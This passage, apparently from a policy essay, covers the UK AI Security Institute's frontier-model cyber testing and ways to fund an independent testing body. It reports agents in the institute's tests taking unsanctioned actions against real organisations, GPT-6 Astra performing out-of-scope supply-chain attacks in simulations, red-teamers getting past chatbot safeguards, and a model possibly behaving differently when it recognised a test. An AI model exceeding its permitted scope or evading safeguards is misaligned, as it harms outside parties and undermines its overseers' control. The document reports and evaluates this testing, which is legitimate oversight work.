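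A month later, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance. If the two versions were equally good, and finished 9 of their 20 attempts between them, a gap of three or more would still occur more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had done so before.

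The first network was easier than a real target, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the test may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens and the model's results were still improving at that limit.

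The institute then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. It belongs to a series the institute developed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

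The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that, with cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have about a 5% chance or less of succeeding 12 times in a row, so this result is much firmer than the one in April.

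But AISI had misconfigured the test. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes its explanation that the models started with more access to internal systems than intended, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore measured what a model can do from inside a network and does not show that the model could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

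For tests like this one, a public body's shortage of compute hardly matters. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so all 23 cost roughly $7,000 in total. If five people had worked on the network for the five months at AISI's top salary, their pay would have come to about $400,000, nearly 60 times as much. A public body needs people who can build hard tests faster than models learn to pass them, and even a developer with a bigger staff would struggle to do that.

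### An accident, and a test that drew on it

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one hacking evaluation 122 times with seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. The agents had live internet access, and their cyber classifiers were off. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, and said the most serious attempts failed.

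The institute was not looking for this behaviour, and its precautions did not prevent it. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The discovery came up to three days after the runs began, compared with about three months for Anthropic's earliest incident. This comparison slightly overstates AISI's performance, because one of its agents set off a security alert. AISI published its findings within about a week, though they were embarrassing for both the institute and the developers.

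By late September AISI had a safer way to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of an exercise, as earlier models had done. Other language models simulated the scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

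The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI thinks the model might try the same thing outside a simulation, but isn't certain. It also accepts that a test based on past incidents won't reveal new kinds of failure, and calls finding those an "urgent and open technical question".

AISI tested Astra before its release but didn't publish the result until 28 September. OpenAI had begun releasing the model on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI could have used the finding before the release, but customers couldn't. The institute was faster in April, when it published its results on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

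These tests also bear on the asymmetry argument's premise about expertise. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In the spring of 2026, its red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. As in METR's security exercises, a small outside team found a weakness in the work of a much larger company. The team reports the weaknesses it finds to the companies, which try to fix them.

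### What public testers have, and what they lack

AISI can draw on secret information about real attackers. Its staff include people from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in May 2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so the public can't judge how much the secret information improves the tests.

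A public body can also give every company's model the same test. AI Security Institute researchers found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer could compare public models itself, but it would need rivals' consent to include versions without safeguards, and readers would suspect it of choosing tests that favored its own model. Governments can also use the result, since the gap suggests how long defenders have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed one.

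AISI has nothing to sell, so it is under no pressure to make a model look safe. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were accused of exaggerating the risks when they disclosed similar incidents, and that this accusation is harder to make against a government body. It is still possible, because alarming results help a testing body ask for money, and the extra £120 million followed a summer of them. But AISI's forecast for Zero Energy underestimated the models, which someone trying to spread alarm would not have done.

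AISI has no legal right to test models, so it can see only what companies agree to show it, when they agree to. The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how leading companies train their models, but AISI says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Perhaps companies describe their general methods but withhold the details, or some share more than others.

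AISI also lacks the means to train a frontier model or do the most compute-intensive further training on one. Its annual budget is less than a tenth of the roughly $1 billion that a large training run costs. Its priority access to public computing helps with research and open-weight models, but closed models stay on their developers' machines.

### What would a larger body cost?

If a government, or several together, hired 300 specialists to examine every frontier model and paid each $400,000, the top FDA scientific salary mentioned earlier, their pay would cost $120 million a year. Support staff, offices and security might cost another $120 million. Compute would add $72 million if ten developers each released four models a year and each model needed $1.8 million of compute, the earlier estimate for a full evaluation.

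300 × $400,000 + $120 million + 40 × $1.8 million = $312 million

Tripling AISI's present budget gives about $264 million, so $300 million a year is a reasonable round figure for the testing body's budget. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The testing body would cost about 0.04% of that. At the planned rate, the four companies would spend $300 million in under four hours, and the equivalent of CAISI's $10 million in about seven minutes.

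Some of the $725 billion is for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers, not for frontier AI. If only half were for AI, the share would still be below 0.1%. Governments and companies can both afford the testing body, so who pays matters more for its independence and for whether its funding lasts.

### Four ways to pay

The UK pays for AISI through general taxation. An annual budget of $300 million would cost each American less than a dollar, or each person in the UK a little over £3. Tax funding puts ministers or legislators in control of the money instead of developers. One country's taxpayers would also be paying for tests that benefit everyone who uses the models, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others.

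A levy would legally require developers to pay, as drug companies do through the user fees that fund much of the FDA's work. Legislators would have to choose what to charge it on. Capital spending is easy to measure, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies that build data centres, so the levy would fall mainly on those suppliers, some of which hardly train frontier models. Revenue from AI would be a better basis. At 0.1%, a company with $50 billion of such revenue would pay $50 million. Companies below a minimum size would be exempt, and the levy, like the FDA's fees, would have to be due whatever the test results.

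A pooled fund, suggested earlier for compute credits, could also pay the assessors. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate, and that the fund choose the assessors. They cite the American energy company Enron as a warning, because its auditor earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. At the 2026 level of spending, 0.05% of the four companies' total would be about $360 million, enough to fund the whole testing body.

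Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, companies that disliked the fund's choice of assessors could stop paying, and the fund would have the same problem as METR with its free credits. The results from Gujarat support central payment and random assignment, but researchers ran the pool there, not the factories. A fund with compulsory contributions would avoid the problem, and would differ from a levy mainly in who spends the money.

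Governments, industry and philanthropists jointly fund research on making AI systems behave as intended through AISI's Alignment Project, according to Greenberg in the Scottish technology site Digit. But companies that fund such research aren't awaiting a verdict on their own products, so the project offers little evidence about whether they would keep funding critical assessments.

Governments can also give assessors computing power directly. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £400 million of chips for the country's AI supercomputer, including £150 million of chips designed to run finished models. Testing mostly requires this kind of computing. Assessors could use the chips to test open-weight models or to have an AI model read transcripts, but not to test most closed models, and assessors would still need money for staff.

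| Source of money | What it would take to raise $300 million a year | Who could cut it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Under $1 for each American, or just over £3 for each person in the UK | Ministers or legislators | Depends on the politics of each budget |
| Levy on developers | $60 million each from five developers, if they paid equally | Legislators | A few rich payers can lobby against it |
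| Voluntary pooled fund | About 0.04% of the four companies' planned 2026 capital spending | The contributing companies | Companies can leave if they dislike the results |
| Shared public computing | Could cover at most the $72 million for compute | The government that owns it | Pays for no staff, and doesn't suit closed models |

A levy fixed by law for several years, paid into a fund that the companies don't control, would probably be the most secure of these. General taxation is the quickest, since it needs no new arrangements, and it funded AISI's growth to its present size in under three years.

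Accepting free computing from developers is cheaper still, and governments are already doing it. HM Treasury announced in October that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new public AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will detect biological threats rather than judge the companies' models, so this is not a direct conflict of interest. But the credits are worth up to three times AISI's yearly budget, and a government that depends on such gifts has a reason to avoid quarrels with the donors.

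### Political control

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal independence, so ministers can change its work without passing a law. They did so in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, gave it its present name and a stronger focus on security. *UK AI Security Institute established*, published by the defence and security trade body ADS Group, says the institute would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech. The narrower remit may have helped it concentrate on the most severe risks, but a later minister could just as easily remove a subject that embarrassed an important investor.

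The department also promotes the AI industry. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that Kyle's statement began with the government's plan to create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. The US Atomic Energy Commission had the same two duties, and it played down its own researchers' doubts about emergency reactor cooling. AISI's results on Astra and Mythos 5 suggest that it can still publish unwelcome findings about companies the government is trying to attract. But it keeps much of its research private, and outsiders can't know whether it withheld any of that research because the findings were awkward.

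Legislators could reduce this risk by making the institute a separate body with a budget fixed for several years and a duty to publish its main results. They would have to leave an exception for secrets, and a committee of legislators with security clearance could check how the institute uses that exception.

### Hiring, and the need for permission

Low pay has not stopped AISI from recruiting, which weakens the objection that governments can never hire skilled people. Keeping them may be harder, because people on a tour of duty intend to leave. The institute does keep the tools and written methods they share. The UK's success might also be hard to repeat elsewhere. A few institutes can attract people who will give up millions to work on the problem, but nobody knows whether there are enough such people to fill 300 posts.

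The more serious objection is that AISI depends on voluntary agreements. It has no regulatory power, so if a company refuses access or grants it for only a few days, AISI can only complain. Companies do benefit from granting access, because AISI's tests help them repair their safeguards and a good result from a government body reassures customers. But they benefit most when AISI finds a fault that is easy to fix, and least when it finds a reason to delay a release.

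Legal power cannot replace the ability to test models well. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos Preview. The EU had the stronger law, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. Anthropic chose a body with a record of competent testing, but it was free to choose none. AISI is a British institute that tests mostly American models, so its access depends on the companies and the American government continuing to allow it.
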